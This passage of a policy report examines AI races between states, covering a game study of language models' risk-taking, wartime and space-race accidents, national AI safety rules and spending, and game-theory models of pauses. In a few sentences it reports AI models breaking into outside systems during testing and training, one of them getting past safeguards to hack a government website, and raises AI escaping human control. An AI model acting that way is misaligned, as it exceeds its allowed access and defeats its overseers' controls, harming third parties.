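|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Position in the race |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last choice |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None clearly |
| People | 56% | Rival's last choice |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Between 73% and 83% | Rival's last choice |
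| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as people but responded differently to its rival. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, whereas people's choices changed little between those groups. GPT-5-nano was careful at every level of risk.

People also varied more than the models. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of each race into eleven common patterns. People played all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 played only two and GPT-5-nano played three of them 95% of the time. A researcher who used one of these models as a substitute for people would therefore miss much of how people behave.

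The models' choices also depended heavily on their instructions, which described a company's executive at one of six levels of risk tolerance, from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-taking raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The models' behaviour in the game is therefore weak evidence of any settled attitude to risk.

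It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model outside the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but got the next state of the race right only 22% of the time. The seven models may have done better, but the study doesn't show that they did.

Neither people nor most of the models behaved as the researchers' theory predicted. In a simulation where players tend to copy successful strategies, the share of unsafe choices falls from 98% to 2% when the maximum risk rises from 60% to 90%. Among people, the share stayed at 56%. Fernández Domingos and Han could match the human results more closely only by assuming that players have a weak tendency to copy successful strategies and often try something else at random. Theories of how states behave in a race should probably allow for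 a similar amount of inconsistency.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, began largely as a race against Germany. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that uncertainty about German progress helped put development ahead of safety. They cite Albert Einstein, who signed a letter in 1939 warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. He told Newsweek in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. Germany had decided against a large bomb programme in 1942.

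Emery-Xu and colleagues also think the Americans became less careful as success looked more certain. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important findings. By 1942 the government could forecast when a bomb would be ready. It raised spending on the project to 0.4% of GDP by 1944 and kept the work secret. But secrecy is different from carelessness, and Emery-Xu and colleagues give no figures for spending on safety. Their main evidence is that the government went ahead with the first test even though some scientists feared it could destroy the world.

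#### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere, according to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023). The bomb's heat could make atomic nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to make the surrounding air fuse too. The reaction could spread only if each newly heated region gained energy from fusion faster than it lost energy as radiation.

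Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a report in which three project scientists calculated that the losses would always be larger. To be cautious, they assumed that nitrogen, the main gas in air, would react much more readily than they expected. Even then, more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material would have had to release all its energy to heat a large enough region to the temperature they feared. The first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

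That report dates from 1946, a year after the first test, although Hackaday places it about six months before the test. Scientists had worked on the problem before the test, but accounts differ on how far they had settled it. The physicist Hans Bethe said in a 1991 interview that the calculations had put the question to rest, according to a transcript quoted by Physics Forums user undefined314. The 1946 report still called for further work, because its argument was complex and lacked good experimental data. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that Teller privately urged a delay and that he and his colleagues stayed worried until after the test.

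Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, recalled thinking that it would be better to lose the race and "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. He said this many years later, when it was easy to sound responsible. Still, the scientists did investigate the danger and found good reasons to think it was extremely small. The case is therefore poor evidence that a race led a government to accept a large risk of catastrophe, though the government did go ahead before every expert was satisfied.

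#### After the Germans dropped out

In late 1944, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, then left the Allied bomb project for reasons of conscience, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States carried out the first nuclear test, called Trinity, on 16 July. *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (2021) gives estimates of its force of 18,000–21,000 tons of TNT. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory, testified in 1954 that he did not think his team had ever worked harder to speed up than after the German surrender.

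By then the project had other reasons to hurry. The United States was still fighting Japan and had spent about $2 billion on the bomb. Officials also wanted a result in time for President Truman's meeting with Stalin at Potsdam. Rivalry with the Soviet Union may therefore have partly replaced the race with Germany. Either way, a project that starts because of a rival can gain enough purpose and support of its own to continue without that rival.

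The more certain danger at Trinity was radioactive fallout. The army prepared for a possible evacuation but did not warn people living nearby, mainly because it wanted to keep the test secret. The Potsdam meeting also left the team less time to wait for good weather. The secrecy and the schedule pressure both made the test more dangerous for those residents, but a country at war might have kept such a test secret even without a competitor.

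Two fatal accidents at Los Alamos show that people also took risks after the wartime race had ended. Harry Daghlian received a lethal dose of radiation in August 1945, a few days after Japan announced its surrender, and Louis Slotin received one in May 1946. Both were experimenting by hand with the same piece of plutonium. Overconfidence and informal working habits are better explanations than a race. After Slotin's accident, the laboratory switched to remote controls for these experiments. Congress transferred the nuclear programme to a civilian commission, but the government continued to build and test bombs.

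### The race to the Moon

Emery-Xu and colleagues note that President Eisenhower did not treat speed as a priority for the American satellite programme until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. An American launch failed that December, and another succeeded in January. In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a person on the Moon before the end of the decade. Both countries lost crews in 1967 while testing new spacecraft.

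#### Apollo 1

Three American astronauts, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee, died on 27 January 1967 when a fire broke out in their Apollo capsule during a rehearsal on the launch pad. NASA's review board could not identify the exact source of ignition but thought an electrical fault most likely. The cabin contained pure oxygen at high pressure and a lot of flammable material. Its inner hatch opened inwards, so the crew could not open it against the pressure. NASA had not classified the rehearsal as hazardous, because the rocket had no fuel.

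NASA was under pressure to meet Kennedy's deadline. A senior Apollo manager had criticised the capsule's manufacturer in 1965 for delays and poor quality, and engineers were still making many changes to the capsule shortly before the fire. But NASA had other reasons for choosing pure oxygen. It allowed a lighter and simpler spacecraft, and NASA had used it on the launch pad in the Mercury and Gemini programmes without a fatal fire, which made the danger easy to overlook. With more time, NASA might have found the faulty wiring but still used pure oxygen.

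NASA did not fly another crew for about 20 months. It replaced much of the flammable material, fitted a hatch that opened outwards in seconds and used a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen on the launch pad. The American government accepted a long delay in the middle of the race but kept its deadline.

The race soon affected NASA's decisions again. In December 1968 NASA sent the Apollo 8 crew around the Moon on the first crewed flight of the Saturn V rocket, although several engines had malfunctioned on the rocket's previous flight. The lunar lander was late, which made a flight without it attractive, and American intelligence had warned that the Soviet Union might send people around the Moon first. Engineers had traced the faults and tested solutions, so the risk was calculated, but NASA would probably have been less eager to take it without a rival and a deadline.

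#### Soyuz 1

The Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died on 24 April 1967, when the parachutes on his Soyuz capsule failed. All three earlier uncrewed tests of the spacecraft had gone seriously wrong, and one had ended in an explosion on the launch pad. The Soviet Union had not flown a crew for two years, and in that time the Americans had flown ten Gemini missions. Historians describe strong political pressure for a new success. The evidence that managers went ahead too early is better than for Apollo 1, because the Soviet managers had already seen the spacecraft fail repeatedly.

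The direct cause was a technical fault that those tests had not revealed. A small parachute failed to pull the main one out of its container, and the reserve parachute then became tangled. Another test flight might have exposed the problem, but it could also have landed normally. The programme had also lost its chief designer, Sergei Korolev, who died in January 1966. Schedule pressure is a reasonable explanation for the decision to put a person on board, but not for the design of the parachute container.

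The Soviet government also stopped crewed flights, and the next one came 18 months later. Engineers redesigned the parachute container and flew the spacecraft several times without a crew. Officials kept most details of the accident secret, so NASA could learn little from it. When rivals hide their accidents, each can have to learn the same kind of lesson from an accident of its own.

### From bombs and rockets to AI

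These cases show that a deadline set by rivalry can contribute to a dangerous decision, but not that races cause more accidents than other large projects, because historians tend to study a few famous races and the disasters in them. A fair comparison would need accident rates for similar programmes with and without rivals. Three more cosmonauts died on Soyuz 11 in 1971, after the Americans had won the race to the Moon. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up, killing seven people. The official inquiry found that an ambitious flight schedule had put pressure on NASA, although by then NASA was mainly trying to satisfy customers and justify the shuttle's cost. An AI company could come under similar pressure from its investors even if its government had no foreign rival.

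The long pauses after Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1 give some reason to hope that governments would also pause after an AI accident if the harm were visible, limited and possible to investigate. Both governments had a clear failure to fix, and each controlled its own programme. Governments would find it harder to respond to an AI accident if a company hid it or experts disagreed about the cause. They might have no chance to respond if the first serious failure were a worldwide catastrophe.

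Physicists knew enough about energy and radiation to estimate how far a bomb was from igniting the atmosphere, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. AI researchers have no comparable equations for whether a new system will escape human control. They can test the system, but it may behave differently outside the test. A government could therefore have applied a rule in 1945 that it would go ahead only after a calculation had ruled out disaster, but it could not yet apply that rule to advanced AI.

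## Have governments put capability ahead of safety?

Governments in the AI race have adopted new safety rules and delayed, narrowed or repealed others. Four kinds of evidence help show how their priorities have changed: how much they spend on safety compared with capability, whether their rules bind companies, whether they enforce those rules, and whether officials gave competition as the reason for changing them.

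Much of what governments call AI safety is content control, which would do little to prevent a catastrophe. A chatbot that refuses banned topics and labels its images as AI-generated may still help someone build a weapon.

### South Korea's rules for the most powerful models

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. According to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, the act requires companies to disclose AI-generated content that people could mistake for real and to manage the risks of "high-impact" AI, which makes important decisions in fields such as energy, transport and finance. It also places additional safety duties on developers of the most powerful models.

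Those additional duties apply only to a model that meets three conditions, as 윤 (2026) explains in *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니*. The model's training must have taken at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), it must use the most advanced technology, and it must pose a grave risk to people's basic rights. The developer must then identify, assess and reduce the risks and monitor the system continuously. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* adds that the science ministry's draft notice covered incident handling and required developers to submit the results of their safety work.

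When the law took effect, the government believed that no model in South Korea or abroad met all the conditions. The computing threshold alone cannot explain this, because Epoch AI has estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about five times that much computing. The other two conditions require judgement, so officials have a lot of freedom to decide which models the law covers.

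The teams in South Korea's model contest have too little computing power to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a practical time. With 1,000 Nvidia B200 GPUs running at 40% of their rated speed, a team would need about three and a half years. But the government plans to buy 10,000 newer GPUs in 2027. Even if these were no faster than B200s, they could reach the threshold in about four months, so the first Korean model to pass it may well be state-funded.

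In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min argues that the government narrowed the law until little of it was left. Min notes that the law's threshold for training compute is ten times the European Union's and that the ministry chose not to add any uses to the high-impact list. But if the computing used to train frontier models keeps growing four- or fivefold a year, they will reach the South Korean threshold only about a year and a half after the EU's.

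Min's broader criticism fits the law's first months well. The government said in January that no domestic service yet counted as high-impact AI either, though fully self-driving cars might later. In practice, only the duty to disclose AI-generated content applied to many companies from the start. That duty addresses a real problem. *Could you be fined for AI content?* (Cho, 2026) reports that 35.2% of the 3,411 online sexual crimes police recorded in a year-long crackdown involved deepfakes. But disclosing AI-generated content does not make a powerful model less likely to cause a disaster.

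### Why the fines have to wait

The largest fine under South Korea's AI Basic Act is 30 million won (about $20,000), less than a tenth of what the government expects to pay for each of its new GPUs. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists what a company can be fined for: failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a local representative, disobeying a correction order or refusing an inspection. Skipping a safety assessment is not listed, so the ministry could fine a developer only for ignoring an order to carry one out. The Act also allows the suspension of a service that threatens safety, which could cost a large company far more than the fine.

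The Ministry of Science and ICT has mostly put off using these powers. It announced a grace period in September 2025 without saying how long it would last, and in November it promised at least a year, according to its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*. During that time it will generally not investigate or fine companies. The US government's International Trade Administration notes an exception for serious social harm, such as deaths or human-rights violations. But to prevent a catastrophe, officials would need to investigate before anyone was hurt.

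Officials gave administrative reasons for the delay, none of which referred to a foreign rival. Chambers' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act* reports that the ministry wanted to minimise confusion for companies, and the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* adds that it wanted to limit the burden on them. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* reported that the ministry had already promised only the "minimum necessary regulation".

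Competition is still a plausible part of the explanation. Officials said they might extend the grace period depending on international standards and market conditions, which ties enforcement in South Korea to what other countries do. Lim Jung-wook of the Startup Alliance, an industry group, said some companies asked why they had to be first, according to The News International's *South Korea passes world's first comprehensive AI law, reshaping global regulation*.

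However, a government with no rivals might also have waited. The ministry was still finalising the detailed rules in late December 2025, a month before the law took effect, so companies had little time to prepare. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the ministry also refused to suspend the duties themselves. The grace period could end as early as January 2027. If the ministry extends it once companies know the rules, confusion will be a much weaker reason for the delay.

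### What South Korea spends on safety

South Korea opened an AI Safety Institute in November 2024 that, unlike the disclosure rules, works on the most serious dangers. Its first director, Kim Myung-joo, said it would study risks including loss of control, malfunctions and misuse, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *Organization* page lists its work as evaluating AI systems, developing safety methods and advising on risks to national security.

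South Korea's AI Safety Institute started with seven staff and had 21 by mid-2025. The table compares it with its British and American counterparts. The American figure comes from Mint's *AI oversight*, and the others come from ZDNet Korea's *英 정부, AI 보안연구소에 '1천200억원' 쏟았다…한국은?*

| Country | Public money for the safety body | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | About £66 million a year (124 billion won) | 130 at the end of 2024 |
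| South Korea | 18.8 billion won in 2025 (about $14 million) | 21 in the first half of 2025 |
| United States | $10 million a year | Not given |

The Korean figure combines 7.2 billion won to run the institute with 11.6 billion won for a separate safety research programme. Britain spends over six times as much, although its economy is similar in size to those of some European neighbours and it has no company at the level of OpenAI or Anthropic. South Korea's spending compares better with that of the United States, whose companies make the models that most need testing.

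Korea JoongAng Daily's *As Korea dives headfirst into AI growth* found that only two of the government's 533 AI projects for 2026 directly addressed harms from AI. One runs a platform where people can report problems such as false answers and criminal misuse, and the other studies social risks. Together they cost 1.4 billion won, or 0.014% of that year's AI budget.

That percentage understates total safety spending, because the newspaper counted only projects that mention harmful effects. If the institute and its research programme received as much in 2026 as in 2025, the total would be about 20 billion won, or 0.2%. This is still very little, though nobody has established what the right share would be. Testing a model costs much less than training one, so a government could take safety seriously and still spend most of its money on capability.

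The clearest security item in Korea's 2027 budget proposal was an allocation of 70 billion won. Money Today's *'AI Budget Plan' Drafted by Government* (2026) describes it as help for smaller companies in dealing with AI threats, while Financial News' *Government to invest 12 trillion won in public AI* (2026) describes it as the development of a Korean AI security model to counter cyber threats. Both may be describing the same project. Either way, the money would defend computer systems from attack and would pay for little or no testing of whether Korea's own frontier model is safe.

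The government proposed 67 times as much, 4.7 trillion won, for GPUs and training data. A science ministry official told Korea JoongAng Daily that the proposal also included a project to test measures against AI's harmful effects, and that there were more such projects if those on safety and reliability were counted. Neither Money Today nor Financial News gives a figure for the safety institute's funding, so it is unclear whether it has kept up with the two-thirds rise in AI spending.

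### Korean proposals for stricter rules

Members of parliament have tried to fill some of the gaps. They proposed nine amendments to the Act between late June and early August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). An opposition amendment would let the state designate and manage models that could threaten national security. One from the governing party would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do. But others would relax the Act, for example by exempting simple photo edits from labelling. None had become law when 안 reported on them.

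The amendments that have passed mostly promote the industry. Three of the articles listed by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) have numbers such as 17-2, which show that parliament inserted them later, and all three are in the chapter on technology and industry. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026) reports that amendments in force since July direct public bodies to consider AI products first when they buy, and support people who have difficulty using AI.

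In October the cabinet approved another amendment, which requires government projects to share the AI training data they produce. Eom Yeol, the ministry's head of AI policy, said good data was needed to raise competitiveness, according to Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026). Competition was therefore an official reason for the amendment, but the amendment does not weaken a safety rule, and it has exceptions for trade secrets, privacy and national security.

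Counting bills gives a mixed picture. The National AI Strategy Committee sorted 274 AI bills proposed by 19 October 2026 into four groups, as OhmyNews reported:

| Aim | Bills |
|---|---|
| Developing AI | 67 |
| Spreading its use | 90 |
| Safety and trust | 15 |
| Preventing misuse | 102 |

There are 157 bills that promote AI and 117 that aim to prevent harm, of which 15 concern safety and 102 target misuse. Parliament clearly has an interest in preventing harm, although much of that interest concerns misuse rather than loss of control.

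In November the committee approved a framework to guide all this legislation. The framework favours amending existing laws and making rules predictable for companies, and calls for an immediate response when officials have confirmed a danger to life or basic rights and found a clear gap in the law. The committee has also set up a task force on superintelligence, which has until June 2027 to propose ten additions to the national plan. Its work may improve preparation for severe risks, but it has not yet placed any duty on developers.

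Companies and lawyers still find the Act unclear. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at a Seoul firm, said in November that it was uncertain who had which duties, and that there were too few procedures for deciding who was responsible when an AI agent caused an accident (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Officials had given such confusion as a reason for delaying fines, and it had lasted for most of the grace period.

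### What China checks before release

China does more than South Korea to check AI before it reaches the public. Under its 2023 measures for generative AI, a company whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register the service. The Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. The registration requirement can delay a product or keep it off the market, which matters more to a company than a small fine.

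But the assessment is mostly about content. The technical standard that companies use lists 31 risks, including incitement to subversion, discrimination and violations of privacy. None of them is a model escaping its developer's control. The assessment overlaps somewhat with preventing disasters, since a model that refuses to give illegal instructions may be harder for a terrorist to use. But a model can answer every question about politics acceptably and still be dangerous if someone gives it access to a power company's computers.

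The measures also leave out models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during tests and training. A similar accident in China could involve a model that its developer had not yet needed to register.

The changes to these measures are unusually direct evidence that China has relaxed a rule. The April 2023 draft required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final version, three months later, asked them to take effective steps to improve its quality, exempted internal research and added more language about encouraging innovation. Chinese companies were then trying to catch up with ChatGPT, so competition is a plausible reason. But companies had also objected that the draft was impractical, and none could have guaranteed the accuracy of billions of web pages.

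China has since added stricter rules in other areas. Rules on human-like AI services, such as virtual companions, took effect in July 2026. The draft required companies to remind people to take a break after two hours and to have an employee take over if a user threatened suicide. ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable some custom agents before the rules began, according to the South China Morning Post, so large companies took the rules seriously even though complying made their products less attractive. The rules protect users from emotional dependence and self-harm, which are serious problems but different from a loss of control over AI.

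### China and catastrophic risks

The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, deals more directly with severe risks, including loss of human control and the use of AI to help make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It recommends ways to reduce these risks, but companies do not have to follow it. China's guidance on catastrophic risks is thus mainly voluntary, although its rules on content are binding.

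| Chinese measure | Binding on companies? | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Yes, for public services | Content, data and users' rights |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, 2025 | No | Wide range, including loss of control and weapons |
| Rules on human-like services, 2026 | Yes | Dependence, self-harm and children |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, 2026 | No, it directs officials | Regulation of new industries, cybersecurity |

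The China AI Safety and Development Association represents the country in discussions with foreign safety institutes. It started in February 2025 as a network of existing universities and research institutes, which makes it useful for talking to foreign scientists. It has no power to approve or block a model, so it is a poor substitute for a regulator.

Figures for Chinese public spending on AI safety are hard to find because neither the Five-Year Plan nor the AI Plus programme sets aside a sum for it, and state universities and laboratories pay for much of the work from their general budgets. China's spending on safety therefore cannot be compared with its spending on capability, as South Korea's can.

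The Five-Year Plan favours letting new technologies develop before regulating them. Angela Huyue Zhang notes in the DigiChina forum that it supports "trigger-based regulation", under which officials step in once a concrete risk appears. The plan also supports "sandboxes", where companies test products such as driverless cars within limits the state sets. Mei Danowski of the research firm Natto Thoughts adds that the plan calls for stronger protection of important computer systems, including backups and disaster recovery.

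Under South Korea's new framework, the government also waits for a confirmed danger before acting. This approach works only if the first accident is small enough to learn from. Backups and tested recovery plans are useful either way because they limit the damage from an attack that officials failed to foresee.

Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC has said that the government will strengthen AI regulation between 2026 and 2030, but Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026), which reported her promise, does not specify which rules would change. Chen links the plan's subdued tone on AI to fears for jobs, so the tone is not good evidence of concern about accidents either.

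### The United States and the European Union

The United States is the clearest case of a government removing a safety requirement and citing competition. President Biden's October 2023 order required companies to report safety test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold South Korea later adopted. President Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed an order aimed at removing barriers to innovation and sustaining America's global dominance in AI.

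Trump would probably have repealed the Biden order even without a Chinese rival. The Republican Party's 2024 platform had promised the repeal, partly because the party thought the order imposed left-wing ideas on AI. The race with China gave him another argument for the repeal and may have made it easier to defend. He had the same mix of motives for his December 2025 order against state AI laws, which also cited AI dominance.

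Individual US states have moved the other way. California, the most important state for technology, passed a law in September 2025 that requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The federal government was trying to prevent such laws at the time. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about 50 times South Korea's.

After several AI incidents in 2026, the US government turned to a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. The companies committed to four layers of safety controls and audits, but Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, audits can reduce the danger by improving safety work, but each company still gains just as much by speeding up.

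The accord is more than the federal government had asked of these companies since the repeal, but less than a law would require. Competition with China probably helped keep it voluntary. Two weeks earlier, 윤 reported that Trump opposed regulation because he feared losing the technology race to China. Trump also opposes regulation more generally, so he might have preferred a voluntary agreement anyway.

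The European Union has delayed part of its AI Act. Duties for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring were due to start in August 2026 but will now start in December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products move to August 2028, according to 송 (2026), in *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*. The European Commission presented the wider set of changes as a way to make Europe more competitive, but it also said the technical standards companies needed were late, which would have been a problem even without competition.

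The delay does not cover the most powerful general-purpose models. 이 and 남 (2026) reported in *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"* that EU officials gained the power to enforce the rules for these models in August 2026. The EU can fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion. It has therefore postponed many rules about everyday uses but kept the ones that matter most for catastrophic risk.

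### Was competition the reason?

In the table, "stated" means that officials gave competition or competitiveness as a reason. "Plausible" means that competition fits the circumstances but other explanations are at least as good, and "unsupported" means that there is little evidence that competition was a reason.

| Decision | Effect on safety | Competition as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's grace period | Later enforcement | Plausible; officials cited confusion and cost |
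| South Korea's high compute threshold | Fewer models covered | Plausible; officials wanted minimal regulation |
| South Korea's 2027 AI budget | Much more money for capability | Stated |
| South Korea's data-sharing amendment | Little direct effect | Stated |
| China's softer final rules in 2023 | Weaker than the draft | Plausible |
| China's 2026 rules on human-like services | Stricter | Unsupported |
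| US repeal of the Biden order | Weaker | Stated |
| US order against state AI laws | Weaker, if it succeeds | Stated |
| White House Accord | More audits, but voluntary | Plausible reason for avoiding a law |
| EU delay of high-risk duties | Later enforcement | Stated, with late standards |

South Korean officials have cited foreign competition as a reason for their heavy spending on AI. Cho Yong-beom, the budget chief, promised in May to support a Korean AI industry that could withstand a global contest for supremacy. He called the next one or two years a "golden time" for becoming a top-three power, according to 머니투데이's *정부 "향후 1~2년, AI 강국 도약 위한 골든타임…재정 적극 지원"* (2026). Joo (2026) reports that the government justified its new frontier project by pointing to the powerful models that foreign companies kept releasing.

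These statements show that competition influenced the budget for capability, but not that officials took the money from safety. South Korea's tax windfall let it spend much more on GPUs without cutting anything, and officials might have left the safety institute small even if no other country had an AI programme. A better test would be a year in which the government had to choose between funding capability and funding safety.

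The Korea AI Action Plan hints at officials' priorities. Its summary begins with economic growth and then refers to the American and Chinese plans of July 2025. One of its twelve areas covers reforming AI regulation, and none has safety in its title. However, safety tasks can appear under other titles, and the separate AI Basic Act already covered some of them.

### Stricter steps during the race

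Rivalry over AI has not stopped Britain from funding safety. Its government wants a larger AI industry, but in October 2026 it announced another £120 million for its AI Security Institute, which tests the most powerful models before release. It also promised £100 million for a laboratory to detect and track biological threats. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the funding to recent incidents, including one in which an OpenAI model got past safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website.

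British officials presented the money as good for growth, arguing that the country would get the economic benefits of AI only if its infrastructure and businesses could withstand attacks. South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, similarly called the AI Basic Act a foundation for becoming a top-three AI power. These arguments are convenient for governments that want to avoid choosing between capability and safety, but they may be right. A hospital is more likely to buy AI if it trusts the product, and a company can plan better if it knows what the law requires.

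The argument that safety helps the industry works best for measures that customers notice, as do companies' own reasons to be careful. Ministers who support safety mainly for this reason may drop the precautions that slow the industry down.

Britain also shows how quickly visible failures can change a budget. It had funded its institute generously before 2026, but the incidents gave the government a strong reason to add money. In South Korea, Lee Hyoung-il, the finance minister, told the AI committee in November that the government should concentrate more on safety, financial markets and inequality. At the same meeting, Bae said that competition between the United States and China was intensifying and that South Korea needed world-class AI soon. The government was pursuing both aims but had put far more money into developing world-class AI.

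### Anthropic's changed pledge

Companies face the same conflict. Anthropic had promised in its safety policy to pause development if it could not provide adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it changed the policy so that it would no longer have to pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

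Here competition was the stated reason for weakening the commitment. Race models predict Anthropic's argument, since a developer that stops alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. But the new condition is likely to fail when people need it most, because in a close race nobody has a significant lead, and every company with such a policy would be free to continue.

Anthropic later slowed down anyway. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had moved the start of its next model's training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said the company had found and fixed 18,000 security problems and might wait longer if safety did not improve enough. The headline of Head Topics' *앤트로픽, AI 모델 출시 6주 연기... 오픈에이아이도 안전성 강화 약속*, a summary of a Korean newspaper report, refers to a delayed release, but the text describes a delay in training.

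Amodei also announced a 14-day wait after each new model's release, meant to limit how fast AI can speed up its own development, and recommended 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. But he made his support for longer delays conditional on China not catching up, and called for tighter controls on chips, on remote access to data centres and on distillation to hold it back.

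## Can rival states slow down together?

Two states that both prefer a joint slowdown in AI may still race, because neither can be sure that the other would slow down too. The heads of AI companies face the same problem. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

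### When would a race stop?

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies developing a dangerous technology, and suggests in a footnote that the model may also apply to states such as the United States and China. Each company advances at a steady speed until it stops for good. Its income rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced company, and no new risk arises once both have stopped. A disaster leaves both with nothing.

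If each company sees immediately when the other stops, the race cannot go past a certain point. At that point, going further would increase a company's income more slowly than it increases the risk of losing everything, even if its rival stood still. A company that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too, so neither has a reason to continue.

That point may come very late. In one example, companies compete for market share while the danger grows. If market share did not depend on progress, the companies would stop after about one period, with a 22% chance of disaster by then. When they compete for it, the race can last about 3.5 periods, and the chance of disaster reaches 78%.

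The result also depends on a stop being permanent, but a country that paused could restart. Fudenberg and Koh expect that threats to restart could then either prolong the race or help end it sooner. Their conclusions change too if existing AI stays dangerous after development stops. Companies then respond to how fast the risk is growing, so a severe but constant risk would not make them stop.

### Slow news and low trust

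When detection is slow, the company that stops first loses ground while its rival keeps racing. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes possible, though both companies might still stop. In the main example, this takes an average delay of more than 15 periods, which is extremely long when each period of racing carries a 63% chance of disaster. Slow detection alone is therefore a fairly weak obstacle to stopping in that example.

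Distrust does more damage. If each company suspects strongly enough that its rival is the kind that will never stop, both race until disaster in every equilibrium (an outcome in which neither gains by changing its plan alone). With moderate trust, they may either stop together or race forever. With high trust, each is willing to stop first, and racing forever becomes less likely as trust grows.

Faster detection can at first make things worse. A company that expects to find out quickly when its rival stops is tempted to keep going until it does, and if both companies do this, neither stops. The table shows the example's results when each company thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop.

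| Average time to detect a stop | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 periods | Both stop at once, or both race forever |
| 0.6 to 2.3 periods | Both race forever |
| Less than 0.6 periods | Stopping first can pay, so the race can end |

An 8% chance is enough here only because the technology is so dangerous. With an average delay of two periods, the companies need to see at least a 9% chance that the rival is willing to stop. If the hazard were 40% lower, that minimum would rise to about 38% under the same formulas. Governments that consider AI only moderately dangerous would therefore need to trust each other much more before they stopped.

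### How long could a pause hold?

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower, much like the United States and China. The follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader halted. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project. Catching up takes longer than the lag because the follower makes much of its progress by learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes. The model matches the two figures only if 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader.

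During the pause, both countries stop improving their AI but keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so the later a follower starts cheating, the more compute it has.

| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 10.3 |
| 12 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 5.7 |

Each country values mutual restraint at 2.5, successful cheating at 3.2 and an open race at 1. If inspectors catch cheating in time, the race resumes and the cheating country gets 1. Cheating is therefore worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average, where p is the chance of being caught in time. Restraint is at least as good when p is 32% or more.

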